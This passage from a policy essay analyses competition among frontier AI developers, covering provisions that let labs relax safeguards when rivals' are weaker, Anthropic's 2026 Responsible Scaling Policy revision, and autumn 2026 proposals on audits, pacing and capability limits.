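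It is hard to tell how much antitrust law deters sharing. Felstead's article gives no example of the government challenging a safety collaboration. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules, which suggests the concern is genuine, but a company that preferred to keep its methods secret could also use the law as an excuse.

### When a competitor's safeguards are weaker

Carelessness can spread between companies too. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks considered competitors' models when deciding how much risk was acceptable. These were the provisions in October 2025:

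| Company | Provision |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer's model is highly capable and lacks comparable ones |
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
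| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Consider how much a model adds to tools that already exist, which may include rivals' models |

Under OpenAI's provision, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if a criminal can use another that is just as capable.

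To apply this reasoning, a company has to judge its competitor's capabilities and safeguards, and then how sharing would affect total risk. Companies find it hard to judge the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was not certain whether the model had passed the capability threshold for stronger safeguards. A competitor's safeguards are even harder to judge, because the competitor may keep some of them secret.

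Even with perfect information, the reasoning fails for accidents, because their harm depends on how many people use each model. Suppose company A has 60% of all users and its model gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, while company B's does so four times. The average across both companies is 2.2 times in a million. If A relaxes its safeguards to B's level, the average rises to 4, an increase of more than 80%, although B's model has not changed.

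Small changes can also compound as companies respond to one another. Five successive adjustments that each raised the risk by 10% would raise it by 61% in total. Williams and colleagues warn that a single careless company could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once.

These provisions strengthen the case for sharing with the least careful developer. If A gives B a method and B uses it, B becomes safer and other companies lose a justification for weakening their own safeguards. The payoff comparison did not include this second benefit.

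### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company promised not to train or deploy a model without safeguards strong enough for that model's abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

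The difference between the industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan is greatest for AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. The recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not steal such a model or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could complete its own plan and still fall short of this, because the plan consists mostly of work it will do, such as ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour.

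#### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and it could no longer do useful safety research. It says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

It also gives practical reasons. Tests could not settle whether models had passed the danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Government action on safety had been slow. One company might not have been able to put in place some of the safeguards the old policy seemed to require on its own. RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

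Since October 2024, Anthropic's old policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic therefore overstates the contrast with the new policy when it describes the old one as a commitment made regardless of what other developers did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author writing in a personal capacity defends the revision with a related point, that the company had always reserved the right to change key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones.

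#### Promises that depend on rivals

The new policy includes three commitments tied to competitors. In the table, a model is "highly capable" if it meets the threshold for replacing research staff or doubling the pace of progress.

| If Anthropic has strong evidence that... | It will... |
|---|---|
| it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
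| every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A developer that commits to matching a competitor's better safeguard is promising to follow in a race to the top. This commitment also gives competitors a reason to publish evidence that their safeguards work. A commitment to match careful competitors suits a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others cooperate too.

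None of the three commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to.

#### Criticism of the revision

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has largely given up firm barriers to releasing a model and will instead rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. The new policy does add some checks. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks from its models, and outside experts must review those reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, though it says these goals are not hard commitments.

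In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI values this transparency but notes that it still relies largely on the company's own reporting. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic, which promotes a race to the top, would then have started a race to the bottom, although a rival that weakened its policy next might have done so anyway.

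### Attempts to change the race in autumn 2026

A common rule might let companies take precautions that competition would keep them from taking alone. Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia tried a voluntary version of this on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (*Free Press Journal*, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding" and lists its four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

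The accord does not set penalties or limit speed, and in Gan's model its audits would not slow the race. None of the four layers involves giving a safety method to a rival. Audits could still expose weak safeguards, but a company that failed one would face only embarrassment unless Congress later made the terms law.

#### Amodei's proposals

Amodei wants to limit speed as well. Earlier in the autumn, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with such evaluators. As Fudenberg and Koh suggested, these evaluators could make pacing easier to sustain if other companies trusted their reports.

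In November Amodei outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Four such waits would add 8 to 12 months to development. In Gan's model, a rule delaying every lab by 12 months cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

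Anthropic also acted alone when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A release pause protects the public from a new model's faults, but it does not by itself slow research inside the company. If Anthropic keeps improving its models in private, the gap between what it has built and what its rivals can see will grow.

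#### Limits on capability

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text.

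Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

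The two companies therefore agree more about the need for a limit than about how to measure it. In the reply, Kaplan shared information about capabilities, which could help enforce a limit but does not by itself make anyone's system safer. An agreement between the companies could also raise the antitrust problem that Felstead describes, since it would restrict what they produce. A law like the one Amodei proposes would largely avoid that problem.

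| Proposal or action | Shares safety methods with rivals | Limits speed | Adds outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | No | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed law | Not directly | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause | No | Delays release, not research | No |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Only if companies publish the evidence for their safeguards | Yes, if a company reaches a limit before its safeguards are ready | Probably, to verify the evidence |
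| Kaplan's reply | No, only capability figures | No | No |

#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. A large company can spread the cost of audits and risk assessments over billions of dollars in revenue, while a small one may be unable to afford them. *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Saanya Ojha's June response to an earlier essay by Amodei, makes a milder version of this point. Ojha believes that he is sincere, but observes that calls for regulation often come from companies that are already large, and that a person can be both sincere and self-interested.

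Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and a law that did so would answer part of the charge of self-interest. The rest is harder to settle, because the same rule can serve a company's interests and reduce the danger. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, for example, a rule that slowed every firm in a crowded race could do both. A law's details would be better evidence than its supporters' motives. Expensive audits with no limit on speed would mainly burden newcomers, while a required wait between generations of the most powerful models would first affect companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.
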